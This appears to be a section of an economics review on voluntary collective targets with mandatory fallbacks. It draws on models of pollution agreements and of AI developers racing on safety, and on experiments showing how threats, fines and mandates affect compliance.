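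With φ = 1 and K = 1, the figures match those for the retroactive tax. If nobody acts, each firm owes 300 in the following period, and every unit it cuts in the voluntary period reduces that bill by 10. Any positive φ gives firms a reason to cut, but the amount depends on φ. At φ = 0.5, each firm cuts 2.5 units and the group misses the target with a total of 45. At φ = 2, a firm would be willing to cut all 10 units, so firms can again share the cuts unequally. Equal shares are the sole equilibrium only when φ = 1/K.

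This design avoids a tax on past emissions, but turnover remains a problem because a firm that arrives after the miss would pay for an excess it didn't contribute to. Measurement errors also matter more, since any error changes what firms owe after a miss, while under a pass-or-fail test an error matters only if it changes the result. A government may also hesitate to charge 300 to a firm whose share of the work would have cost 25, and firms that foresee this will take the threat less seriously.

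### When a few firms do the work for all

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, ask whether free riding must ruin a collective agreement. In their model, an industry of identical firms has to keep total emissions under a cap. Each firm decides whether to join a group whose members divide the necessary cuts equally. If the industry misses the cap, every firm pays a tax on all its own emissions, whether it joined or not.

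They find that a group willing to meet the target always exists, and that the only stable one is the smallest group whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. In the six-firm example, each firm would pay 75 under the tax: 25 to cut 5 units and 50 in tax on the 5 it still emits. Four firms could meet the target by cutting 7.5 units each, at a cost of about 56 per firm, while the two firms outside the group would pay nothing. Three firms would have to cut 10 units each, at a cost of 100 per firm, and would rather face the tax. A group of four is therefore stable, because if one member left, the other three would give up on the target and the leaver would pay 75 instead of 56. A group of five or six is not stable, because one member can leave knowing that the rest will still meet the target.

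The industry pays 225 under this arrangement and 450 under the tax, so it has good reason to lobby for the agreement. But the tax costs society less. Tax payments only move money from firms to the government, and cutting emissions costs 150 under the tax, compared with 225 under the agreement. Free riding in this model doesn't increase pollution, but it makes cutting emissions more expensive.

The agreement may still be worth the extra cost. A regulator can judge it by measuring only total emissions, whereas the tax requires measuring each firm's emissions. Dawson and Segerson also cite their earlier finding that an agreement costs society less than the fallback, even with free riders, when the fallback is an inflexible rule instead of a tax. In *Emission Control by Voluntary Agreements*, Kim and Moschini find that an agreement can improve on both a tax and no policy when competition among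 firms is limited and some consumers care about the environment.

The result depends on strong conditions. The tax must be certain to follow a missed target and, in the model, must follow immediately. Members must notice when someone leaves, and the leaver must expect the others to give up. Inaction by every firm is also a stable outcome whenever a single firm would not meet the cap alone, although Dawson and Segerson think firms might be expected to avoid it because they all do at least as well under the agreement. The model also does not predict which firms will take part. If costs are unequal, the burden may even fall on the firm with the higher costs. Each of the six firms would rather be one of the two outsiders, and the deadline may pass while they hold out for that position.

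Dawson and Segerson (2000), an earlier version under the same title, concludes that the proportion of free riders doesn't rise with the size of the industry if the cap is equally strict. That is true in the model, but the agreement looks more fragile in a large industry. With 60 firms and a target of 300, a group of 35 meets the target at a cost of about 73 each. If one left, the remaining 34 would have to pay about 78 each, compared with 75 under the tax. The group holds together because each member expects the other 34 to abandon the agreement over that difference of 3 if it leaves, but in practice firms could hardly estimate their costs so precisely.

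Real agreements show some sign of this problem. A 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, quoted by Dawson and Segerson, found that agreements made through trade associations tend to have many free riders among small and medium-sized firms. According to the survey, this might do little harm to the environmental result but could threaten the stability of the whole agreement.

### Individual and collective triggers

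All these difficulties come from a collective trigger, under which the group's overall result decides whether everyone faces the fallback. With an individual trigger, each firm has its own target and faces the fallback only if it misses that target. A firm in the example would compare the 25 it costs to cut 5 units with its own penalty for not cutting them. The other five firms' plans would not affect this choice, so firms could neither free ride nor fail to coordinate.

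However, the regulator would have to measure every firm, which it can't afford to do for farm runoff. It would also have to divide the work among the firms. If three of the six firms had costs twice as high as the others, equal targets of 5 would cost 225 in total, while the cheapest division would cost 200. To set the cheapest targets, the regulator would need to know each firm's costs. A collective target lets firms find that division themselves, if they can agree on it and hold one another to it. Kotchen and Segerson review such schemes in *The Use of Group-Level Approaches to Environmental and Natural Resource Policy* and conclude that when meeting the target takes coordination, success depends on whether the group has, or can create, a way to organise and enforce that coordination.

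Florida's tax credit combined the two kinds of trigger, because single landowners could also qualify for the minimum tax on their own results. A similar option would remove the "nobody acts" equilibrium from the six-firm example. With X̄ at 25, a firm that could avoid the tax of 50 by proving its own cut of 5 would make that cut even if it expected the others to cut nothing. The regulator would need to check only the firms that applied. But firms with this option would have less reason to help or press their neighbours, since they would no longer depend on the group's result.

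The Florida permits used the triggers in sequence, and farms were assessed individually only if the whole area missed its target. This saves the cost of individual assessments when the group succeeds. It also reduces the incentive to free ride, because a farm that leaves the work to others can expect the heaviest demands if the group misses.

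## Models of AI developers in a race

In the models so far, a farm that cuts its runoff pays for the work but loses no customers to a neighbour that does nothing. AI developers compete with one another, so a developer that spends time on safety may also lose the lead to a faster rival. How much a developer gains by missing a safety target therefore depends on whether its rivals meet theirs.

### What skipping safety work is worth

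*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a two-developer race that lasts 100 rounds on average. In each round a developer works either safely, at a cost c and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a higher speed s. The two divide a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the two share if they tie. A developer that works unsafely loses everything with probability p_r, the chance of a disaster.

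In the main settings, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. A developer that works the same way throughout earns, on average per round:

- B/200 + b/2 − c = 51 if both work safely;
- b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 if it works safely and its rival doesn't;
- (1 − p_r) × (sB/100 + sb/(s + 1)) = (1 − p_r) × 152.4 if it works unsafely against a safe rival;
- (1 − p_r) × (sB/200 + b/2) = (1 − p_r) × 77 if both work unsafely.

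| Chance of disaster (p_r) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 62 | 122 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 31 | 61 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 8 | 15 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 0.6, a developer does better by working unsafely whatever its rival does, although both would do better if they both worked safely. Skipping safety work gains a developer 10 per round against a safe rival and 30 against an unsafe one, while the safety work costs only 1. A penalty equal to the cost of compliance could be enough for the farms but would be much too small here.

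Han and colleagues then let a population of developers copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the risk is below about 0.33 (1 − 1/s), developers all work unsafely, which is also the best outcome for them. Above about 0.78 (1 − 1/(3s)), safe work spreads without any help. Between these limits, unsafe work spreads even though safe work would be better for every developer. A bigger speed advantage (s) raises both limits, to 0.67 and 0.89 when s is 3.

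These comparisons include only the developers' own payoffs. In the model, the unsafe developer loses its gains if there is a disaster, and nobody else is harmed. If a disaster also harmed the public, unsafe work would be the best outcome over a smaller range of risks.

People in a laboratory race with the same two speeds responded more to their rivals than to the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, set the maximum chance of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants worked unsafely about as often at 90 percent as at 60. They were more likely to work unsafely just after their opponent had, and falling behind also made unsafe choices more common. These patterns come from exploratory analyses run after the planned tests found nothing, so they need to be replicated.

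### Punishing all risk-taking, or only broken pledges

A regulator could slow down every developer that works unsafely. In the model, a sanction of 1 cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is slower than a safe developer's. At a risk of 0.6, the developers need this sanction. At a risk of 0.2, it pushes them into safe work that earns each of them 51 instead of 62. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. The regulator could avoid it by punishing only when the risk is high, but early in a technology's life nobody can measure the risk well.

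Their alternative is a pledge to work safely, which takes effect only if both developers sign. A signatory that then works unsafely faces the sanction, while a developer that refuses to sign faces none. This leaves five strategies:

- sign, keep the pledge and punish a partner who breaks it;
- sign and keep the pledge, but leave the punishing to others;
- sign and cheat;
- refuse and work unsafely;
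- refuse and work safely anyway.

If one developer refuses to sign the pledge, a rival that would have kept it works unsafely instead, so refusing gives no advantage. At a risk of 0.6, a developer that refuses gets 31 from the unsafe race that follows, whereas two that sign and comply get 51 each, less any small cost of making the pledge. Cheating would bring 61 if it went unpunished, so the sanction has to take away more than 10. At a risk of 0.2, refusing is worth 62 and complying 51, so developers openly refuse and go unpunished, and the regulator doesn't need to know whether the risk is high or low.

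| Chance of disaster, with s = 1.5 | Sanctions on all unsafe work | Sanctions on broken pledges only |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Too much safe work over much of the range, if punishing is cheap and effective | Developers refuse to sign and work unsafely, as suits them best |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Too little safe work over much of the range, if punishing is costly | More safe work at 0.6; safe work dominates either way by 0.75 |
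| Above 0.78 | Safe work dominates | Safe work dominates |

"Cheap and effective" here means that the punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from the cheat. When the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, some developers sign and cheat. The results are similar if an outside institution punishes the cheats, although halving its sanction to 0.5 weakens the effect in the middle range.

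The model assumes that each developer learns after every round, without error, whether its partner worked safely. The punisher is either the partner that kept its word or a body outside the race, such as the European Union, and the model leaves out the outside body's costs. Developers also learn by copying successful strategies in a population of 100. In reality, only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and they may race only once.

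The assumption that somebody will punish unsafe developers is also doubtful. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models the regulator as a player that pays to enforce the rules, pays more to punish a developer, and receives funding that depends only on whether people use AI. The regulator therefore always does better by not enforcing, however severe the punishment would be for the developer. Enforcement can survive if the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers, or if users avoid AI systems whose regulator has a bad reputation.

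In a model by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), presented in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, bad publicity can replace an official sanction because users who trust good reporting avoid unsafe products. Safe development collapses if the reports are too unreliable, or if investigating or working safely costs too much.

### How a low safety floor can backfire

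A developer can also leave safety work to a company further along the supply chain. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The generalist moves first and sets the system's initial level of safety. The specialist can then raise that level, and the two divide the revenue, which increases with the final level. A regulation *backfires* if the final product is less safe than it would have been without regulation.

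In the simplest version, the generalist pays x² to bring safety from zero to x, the specialist pays y² to raise it by a further y, and revenue equals the final safety level. If they split revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.50.

Laufer and colleagues then require the specialist to reach 0.49. The two companies renegotiate, the generalist takes about 88 percent of the revenue, and the product ends up at exactly 0.49. This table applies the same formulas to several floors but keeps the split equal, which makes the cause easier to see.

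| Safety floor | Generalist's level | Final level | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 on the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the generalist, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

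Without a floor, any safety work the generalist skips lowers the final level, because the specialist adds 0.25 regardless. With a floor of 0.40, the specialist has to reach 0.40 even if the generalist contributes nothing. The generalist's share of revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it no longer spends 0.0625 on safety, so it comes out ahead.

When the companies split the revenue equally, floors between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire, and lower floors change nothing. The companies would reach 0.50 without regulation, and a floor at or above that level can't backfire as long as the product is still worth making. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level always backfires unless one company takes all the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the generalist gets a larger share.

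Floors on both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, as in the last row. The companies could not reach that result by a promise alone, because once the generalist had kept its side of the promise, the specialist would gain by adding only 0.25.

Whether minimum safety levels backfire may depend on how the model describes the market. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), several specialists compete with one another, and minimum safety levels raise investment whether they apply to the specialists or to the provider. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their model's simple cost curves and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The order of events may matter too. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fee, so skimping on safety can weaken its bargaining position. Tsoy's model covers everyday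 errors such as toxic text or bad advice, but not catastrophes.

### A fallback that developers would welcome

The payoffs in the models by Han and colleagues and by Laufer and colleagues suggest how developers would respond to a mandatory fallback, though neither model includes one. In Han and colleagues' model, a developer can refuse the pledge and never face a rule, while in Laufer and colleagues' model the floor applies from the start.

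Suppose the fallback in Han and colleagues' race is a law that makes both developers work safely. At a risk of 0.6, each would get a payoff of 51 under the law and 31 in an unsafe race, so the threat of the law doesn't deter them from missing the voluntary target. A developer could skip safety work during the voluntary stage, build a lead and then welcome the law. In Segerson and Miceli's model, by contrast, the firm always wants to avoid the mandate.

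To deter developers from missing a target, the fallback would have to put a heavier burden on the developer that missed than on the others, for example through a fine or tighter limits on that company alone. It would also have to take effect before the race ends, because the prize accounts for 50 of the 51. If developers would welcome the law, the voluntary stage mainly delays something that would help them, although it may still be useful while officials work out what the law should require.

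A weak fallback on specialists has a similar flaw. The generalist earns more with a floor of 0.40 on the specialist than with no floor, so it would have a reason to let the voluntary target fail.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also finds that competing developers would gain from a rule that binds all of them. In the model, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a rule, they take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 percent. The inputs come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less. The White House Accord, a voluntary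 agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't slow the race in the model, because it has no penalties and no limit on speed.

### When the fallback is the race itself

In some recent models, the fallback after a breach is a return to racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more capable firm moves beyond what safety research can handle.

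Whether the firms hold back depends on how much profit they would give up. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced, and safety research advances at half the racing speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research then reduces growth by about 10 percentage points a year. If the risk of disaster is constant once the firms go too far, both prefer mutual restraint when that risk exceeds about 10 percent a year.

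Even then, restraint isn't guaranteed. In the equilibria where firms respond only to the current state of the race, they race when risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate risk either can happen, much as the group of polluters could meet its target or do nothing. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of future racing can restrain firms now. The threat is less effective if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because the firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

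A firm that punishes another by racing also endangers itself. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that catches another breaking an agreement would actually restart the race if the strategic advantage it could still win is worth more than the extra development cost and the extra risk of catastrophe. In the paper's illustrative numbers, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0 to each, and breaking the agreement while the other country keeps it is worth 3.2 to the country that breaks it.

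A safer fallback would be a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a proposal under which developers have one auditor test all their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If any model fails, all the developers pause certain work. The proposal has an indicator, a trigger and a collective consequence, but it relies on private contracts and nobody has modeled it formally. It might also count as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, a problem under antitrust law that would not arise if a law required the pause.

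## What experiments show about threats and compliance

In the models, firms work out what a missed target would cost them and correctly guess what the others will do. Experiments can test both assumptions and show whether a threat makes people less willing to do what they would have done without it.

### Six farms on a river

The closest test of a voluntary target with a mandatory fallback was a 2006 laboratory experiment at Cornell University. Suter and colleagues recruited participants who had all taken an economics class, put them into groups of six, and had each person run an imaginary farm. Without a policy, a farm earned the most by emitting 20 units a round, and participants emitted about that much for five rounds.

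For the next 18 rounds, each group faced one of six policies meant to cut its total emissions from 120 units to 72, or 12 per farm. Two were plain taxes on that total. The other four began with a voluntary round. If the group emitted more than 72 units, the tax applied for three rounds, and then the group got another voluntary round.

Everyone paid 2,500 tokens for each taxable unit of the group's pollution. The policies counted taxable units from different pollution levels: 72, 66, 50, or a level that dropped by one unit for every unit by which the group had overshot. Under one policy, group members could also talk for up to five minutes before every fifth round, but they could not threaten or pay one another.

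An equal share of the cut cost a farm about 6,700 tokens a round, or ten cents in real money. A miss followed by three rounds exactly on target cost each farm 45,000 tokens in tax if the tax counted from 66, and 165,000 tokens, or about $2.36, if it counted from 50. So even the milder fallback cost a farm nearly seven times what it saved by skipping its share.

| Policy | Rounds in which each of the four groups met the target voluntarily | Efficiency (%) | Efficiency if damage rises steeply above the target (%) |
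|---|---|---|---|
| Tax only, counted from 72 | – | 82 | 54 |
| Tax only, counted from 50 | – | 64 | 29 |
| Voluntary round, then tax from 66 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 80 | 59 |
| Voluntary round, then tax from 50 | 0, 5, 18, 0 | 75 | 45 |
| Voluntary round, then tax that grows with the miss | 0, 0, 0, 14 | 82 | 67 |
| Voluntary round, then tax from 50, with talking | 18, 14, 18, 18 | 98 | 95 |

Efficiency here is the share of the possible gain to society that a group achieved, counting both the damage from pollution and the cost of cutting it. A group that cut nothing would score zero.

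Eight of the twelve groups that could not talk never met the target voluntarily. A group that always missed had only five voluntary rounds, because the tax applied in the other 13. Two groups met the target at first, one for six rounds and the other for five, but neither met it again after its first miss.

### Why most people complied and most groups failed

In the first voluntary round, before anyone had seen how the others would act, most participants did their share. Among the 24 people under each policy who could not talk to each other, 17 cut enough when the tax counted from 66, 21 when it counted from 50, and 20 when it grew with the size of the miss.

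Although those rates are high for individuals, they are too low for groups of six to succeed reliably. If each member has a 71 percent chance of doing enough (17 out of 24), all six do so only about 13 percent of the time. At 88 percent, the figure is 45 percent. A member who cuts more than 12 requires can make up for another's lapse, but unless the members talk, none of them knows that this is necessary.

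Suter and colleagues suspect that most of those who cut too little had misread the payoffs. When the tax rose with the size of the shortfall, a farm gained by cutting no matter what the others did, yet four out of 24 people still cut too little. In a side experiment, each person had an individual target, so the others' choices didn't matter, and two out of eight failed to cut in the first policy round. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some failures had nothing to do with distrust.

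The heavier tax helped because it made cooperation worthwhile for people with less confidence in the others. With the milder tax, counted from 66, doing one's share paid off only if each of the other five was at least about 68 percent likely to do theirs. With the heavier tax, counted from 50, that figure fell to about 53 percent. The actual compliance rate under the milder tax was 71 percent, which barely justified cooperating, so people could stop after a disappointing round or two. Average emissions in the voluntary rounds rose from 14.8 units per farm in the first half of the policy stage to 17.3 in the second under the milder tax, and from 12.9 to 14.2 under the heavier one.

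In the rounds when the heavier tax was in force, farms could lower their bills by cutting emissions more than the target required, and they emitted only 9 to 9.5 units each. These extra cuts cost more than they were worth to society. They also made the tax less expensive for farms, which may have weakened the threat.

Talking made a much bigger difference than the size of the tax. Groups that could talk met the target in every voluntary round except one, which a group missed because a member typed the wrong number. This fits the theory of group targets, in which members can believe one another's promises. Free riding was also rare. Groups that could not talk and faced the tax from 50 met the target in 23 rounds, and only one of those rounds involved a member cutting less than their share while another made up for it.

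No group could talk while facing a plain tax, and earlier experiments had found that talking greatly improved results under a tax as well. The 98 percent score therefore doesn't prove that a voluntary stage does better than a tax whose payers can talk to one another. The policies without talking scored about as well as the plain tax counted from 72, but groups that kept missing the target spent most of their rounds under a tax. Those groups' results came mostly from the fallback, which a real regulator would have had to pay to run.

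### Threats that may be empty

In the Cornell experiment, missing the target always triggered the tax. The experiment therefore tested how severe the fallback must be, but not how people respond when they doubt it will be imposed.

Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013) studied threats that nobody had to carry out. Participants contributed to a common fund and could announce in advance how they would punish others who gave too little. After seeing the contributions, they chose their actual punishments. Contributions rose significantly, although the group as a whole became better off only in the later rounds.

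In another version, players could also punish anyone who did not punish as announced. People then made milder threats, and cooperation and earnings fell to or below the level reached without threats. Part of the benefit of threats seems to have come from ones that people would not have made if they had been accountable for them. Governments differ from fellow players, but they too may hesitate to announce a fallback if they would face consequences for not imposing it.

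### Losing a subsidy instead of paying a tax

Taxing farms for river pollution is politically difficult almost everywhere, but many farms already receive public money that a government could withhold. Segerson and Wu expected withholding that money to work as well as a tax. Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer tested this in the laboratory in *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*.

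Their version has no separate voluntary stage. When the group's pollution exceeds the target, everyone's subsidy shrinks by a fixed amount for each unit of excess, just as a tax bill would grow. But the subsidy can't fall below zero. Once pollution is high enough to wipe it out, polluting more costs a farm nothing, so a group that expects to lose the whole subsidy has no reason to cut. In theory this creates a second equilibrium in which everyone pollutes.

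Despite that problem, the subsidy cut reduced pollution as effectively as the tax, and both brought it close to the level best for society. But the threatened loss must be large enough. Many farms in the United States would have something to lose, because subsidised insurance covers nearly 90 percent of cropland there, at a public cost of about $7 billion a year. The experiment assumed that every farm had a subsidy, but a farm without one would face no threat.

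Palm-Forster and colleagues also tried an individual exit similar to the one in Florida's tax law. A farm that paid for a verifiable conservation technology kept its full subsidy whatever the group did. Many more participants bought the technology, but total pollution was no lower than under the subsidy cut alone. Society was worse off because participants reduced pollution in a more expensive way than they would have chosen without the guarantee. The exit may still be worthwhile if it makes the policy fairer and therefore easier to pass.

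### A fine that reduced what people gave

In all these experiments, people started out doing nothing for the environment, and the threat gave them a reason to act. But some people and firms would act without a threat, and a threat might make them less willing to. Researchers call this effect crowding out, and penalties and payments can also cause it.

The evidence is easy to misread unless a threat held in reserve, a penalty already in force and public support for a policy are kept separate. A threat can work without anyone paying the penalty. If the threat fails, imposing the penalty can still change behaviour, as it did in the tax rounds at Cornell. People can also oppose a compulsory measure in a survey but obey it once it is law.

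In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003), Fehr and Rockenbach studied the effect of a threat in a game between an investor and a trustee, who played together only once and never learned each other's identity. Each started with 10 units of money. The investor could send any part of their 10 units to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. The investor also named an amount for the trustee to send back, but the trustee could return as much or as little as they liked.

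Some investors could also decide in advance to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than requested. The trustee knew about this decision before choosing what to return.

| Average per pair | No fine available | Investor announced the fine | Investor could have used the fine but declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Units the investor sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Units the trustee returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
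| Share of the tripled money returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's final earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Trustees returned least when they faced the fine and most when the investor had chosen not to use it. In the second case the investor had given up the fine altogether, so the result is not evidence for keeping a penalty in reserve, although it is sometimes read that way. A voluntary target with an automatic fallback looks more like the first case, because it sets an amount and penalizes the other side for falling short. On this reading, the experiment suggests that such a fallback could reduce compliance.

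How serious a warning this result is depends partly on the size of the fine, which was small. A purely selfish trustee would return up to 4 units to avoid it, while investors on average asked for about two-thirds of the tripled money, or 20 units if the investor had sent all 10. The threat was therefore enough to offend trustees but too weak to enforce the request. At Cornell, by contrast, the penalty was several times the cost of complying.

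Investors also chose whether to use the fine, and those who declined it sent more money, which encourages trustees to return more. After allowing for the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach found that the fine lowered returns by about 4.6 units. Across all 45 pairs that had the option, however, trustees returned about 8.2 units on average, slightly more than the 7.8 in pairs without it. As a share of the money received, they returned less, about 36 percent compared with 41. Making the fine available thus mostly widened the gap between trusting and distrustful pairs.

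Fairness seems to explain much of the difference. When investors asked for no more than an equal split of the earnings, the fine reduced returns from 43 to 35 percent of the tripled money, a drop that could be due to chance. When they asked for more than an equal split, the fine reduced returns from 60 to 22 percent, and nearly half of the trustees who faced it returned nothing. Fehr and Rockenbach contrast this with experiments on common funds, where punishing free riders strengthens cooperation because people regard the punishment as legitimate.

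Fehr and Rockenbach repeated the test with 50 new pairs, this time showing investors how earlier trustees had responded to the fine. The pattern recurred, and 34 of the 50 investors chose the fine even though they could see that it tended to lower returns. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that these investors wanted to punish cheats. Officials and voters may favour a tough fallback for the same reason, whether or not it improves compliance.

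Business leaders respond similarly. Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, compared chief executives with students in a trust game. The executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than the students, but threats of a penalty made both groups less trustworthy. Both groups were most trustworthy towards partners who could have threatened a penalty and chose not to. Most people in both groups still used the threat, although the executives did so less often.

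### When a minimum replaces goodwill

A fallback is often a compulsory minimum. *Willing or complying?* (Barreiro-Hurle, Dessart and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2006 experiment in which Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one participant set a minimum amount that another had to give. People gave less to a partner who had set one. The minimum prevented the most selfish choices but discouraged some people who would willingly have given more than it required.

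Barreiro-Hurle and colleagues tested the same worry on 600 farmers in Germany, Spain and Poland. Each farmer received 300 tokens and had to give some to the environment. They could voluntarily give more and get back 90 percent of the extra, much as European farm schemes compensate farmers for green practices. One farmer in twenty received real money for one decision, and the tokens given to the environment paid for planting trees.

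| Compulsory contribution | Average voluntary contribution | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| 40 | 42.5 | 82.5 |
| 90 | 19.1 | 109.1 |

Raising the minimum contribution from 5 to 40 did not increase the total on average, because farmers cut their voluntary contributions by the same amount. Raising it to 90 increased the total by about a third. Most farmers had already been giving well over 40, so that minimum required little change, but the average farmer had been giving less than 90.

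Voluntary giving fell partly because the compulsory contribution came with no compensation, which left farmers poorer, and poorer people give less. A comparison group lost the same income without facing a higher minimum. A loss of 35 tokens lowered their voluntary contributions by 18, about half as much as the equally costly rise in the minimum did. A loss of 85 tokens had about 60 percent of the effect of the equivalent rise. The rest of the fall may reflect resentment or a feeling of having already done one's part.

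Other experiments found more favourable results for minimums. Barreiro-Hurle and colleagues report that a compulsory minimum raised average contributions in group games and total payments into a climate fund in a test with the general public. In one experiment, farmers who had faced a minimum continued to give more after it ended, perhaps because they had learned from it what others considered normal. The crowding out that Falk and Kosfeld found may be real but smaller than the increase from a well-chosen minimum.

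### What people say about enforced measures

In the spring of 2020, Schmelz (2020) surveyed 4,799 people in Germany for *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*. The survey covered a contact-tracing app, vaccination, limits on contacts, limits on travel, and masks. People rated how far they would agree to follow each measure if the government strongly recommended it, and again if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance.

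The gap between voluntary and compulsory use was widest for the app. When use was voluntary, 36 percent fully agreed to use it, compared with 18 percent when it was compulsory. The share who rejected it completely was 22 percent when use was voluntary and 41 percent when it was compulsory. Average agreement was also lower under enforcement for vaccination and limits on contacts, but about the same either way for travel and masks.

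Schmelz calls people control-averse if they agreed less with a measure when it was enforced, meaning that they disliked it because it was enforced. They made up between 25 percent of respondents (for travel) and 40 percent (for the app). Roughly half of respondents gave the same answer whether or not the measure was enforced. Only 7 percent were control-averse on all five measures, so most people's reactions depended on what the government wanted to enforce. People who trusted the government were less control-averse, as were older people who had lived under the East German regime.

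These answers measure support, because Schmelz deliberately asked about attitudes and not about whether people would obey. She says the results don't imply that enforcement would fail. In another German survey that she cites, the vast majority said they would comply with a compulsory mask rule. Downloads of the app in its first six weeks equalled about 37 percent of the phones able to run it, which is some evidence that the answers about voluntary use matched behaviour. The answers about enforcement couldn't be checked in this way because the app wasn't compulsory during that period.

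Support for compulsion can also fall as a problem gets worse. Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, surveyed 2,653 Germans in the spring of 2020 and again that autumn. Daily infections rose fifteenfold between the surveys, but the share who fully agreed to be vaccinated under a mandate fell from 44 to 28 percent. Support for voluntary vaccination hardly changed, so people seem to have turned against compulsion rather than the vaccine. Agreement to vaccination under a mandate fell most among people who had lost trust in public institutions, although average trust remained high.

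A government that plans to impose a mandate only if too few volunteer could therefore find that support for the mandate has fallen by the time it is needed. This risk is greatest with a discretionary fallback, which depends on political support after the target is missed.

Schmelz and Bowles also offer a reason to try the voluntary stage first. In their model of vaccination, people become more willing to get vaccinated as they see others do so. The effect is stronger when vaccination is voluntary, because choosing a vaccine shows more confidence in it than getting one under a mandate. If early uptake is high enough, voluntary vaccination can spread until it passes the target. If uptake stalls below the target, only enforcement can raise it to that level.

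That sequence resembles a voluntary target with a fallback, but it leaves out the effect of announcing the fallback in advance. If people knew a mandate might follow, they might think early volunteers were only trying to avoid it, which would weaken the signal. The surveys asked about voluntary and compulsory vaccination, but not about a mandate that would apply only if too few people volunteered.

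### Letters to suspected evaders

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable to threats. Austrian households with a television or radio had to register and pay a yearly fee of more than €200. In 2005, Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler worked with the agency that collected the fee to send letters to a random 95 percent of more than 50,000 suspected evaders and nothing to the rest (*Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, 2013).

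Within 50 days, 7.7 percent of people who got a letter had registered, compared with 0.8 percent of those who didn't. Adding a threat that an inspector would follow up if the person didn't reply raised registrations by about one more percentage point. Telling people that paying was a matter of fairness didn't raise registrations further, and on average neither did telling them that 94 percent of households paid.

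The agency enforced the rules in the same way whatever the letter said, so only recipients' view of the risk could differ. In a separate survey, Fellner and colleagues found that any letter raised the risk people expected, and the threat raised it a little further. The ordinary letter was therefore partly a threat too, though it also made registering easier by including a form and a prepaid envelope. The explicit threat had no effect on recipients who ran no real risk of a penalty.

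There was little sign of a lasting backlash. Six months later, 3 percent of those who had registered after a threat had cancelled, compared with 1.6 percent of those who had registered after a letter without one. But the agency had picked these households because it suspected them of breaking the law, so most probably had little goodwill to lose. The experiment shows that a believable threat can get reluctant people to comply, but not how it would affect those who already want to. The households also had an existing legal duty and could not avoid a future rule by meeting a target.

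Richer targets may respond differently to threats. Fellner and colleagues cite an experiment in which the tax authority warned people in Minnesota of a probable audit. Those with low and middle incomes reported more income, but those with high incomes reported less tax due. The wealthy may have treated the audit as a negotiation and started with a low offer. Companies have their own lawyers and accountants, so they may respond more like the high earners.

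### From students and citizens to companies

The coordination problem seen at Cornell is probably the result that applies best to real companies, because it comes from the payoffs and from guesses about what others will do. Companies should misread the payoffs less often than novices in a one-hour session. But the laboratory farms had identical costs, an obvious equal split and perfectly measured emissions. Companies with different costs would have to agree on who does what, and five minutes of talk would not be enough. Competition law may also restrict what they can discuss, so a government that wants a collective target to work may have to organise the discussion itself.

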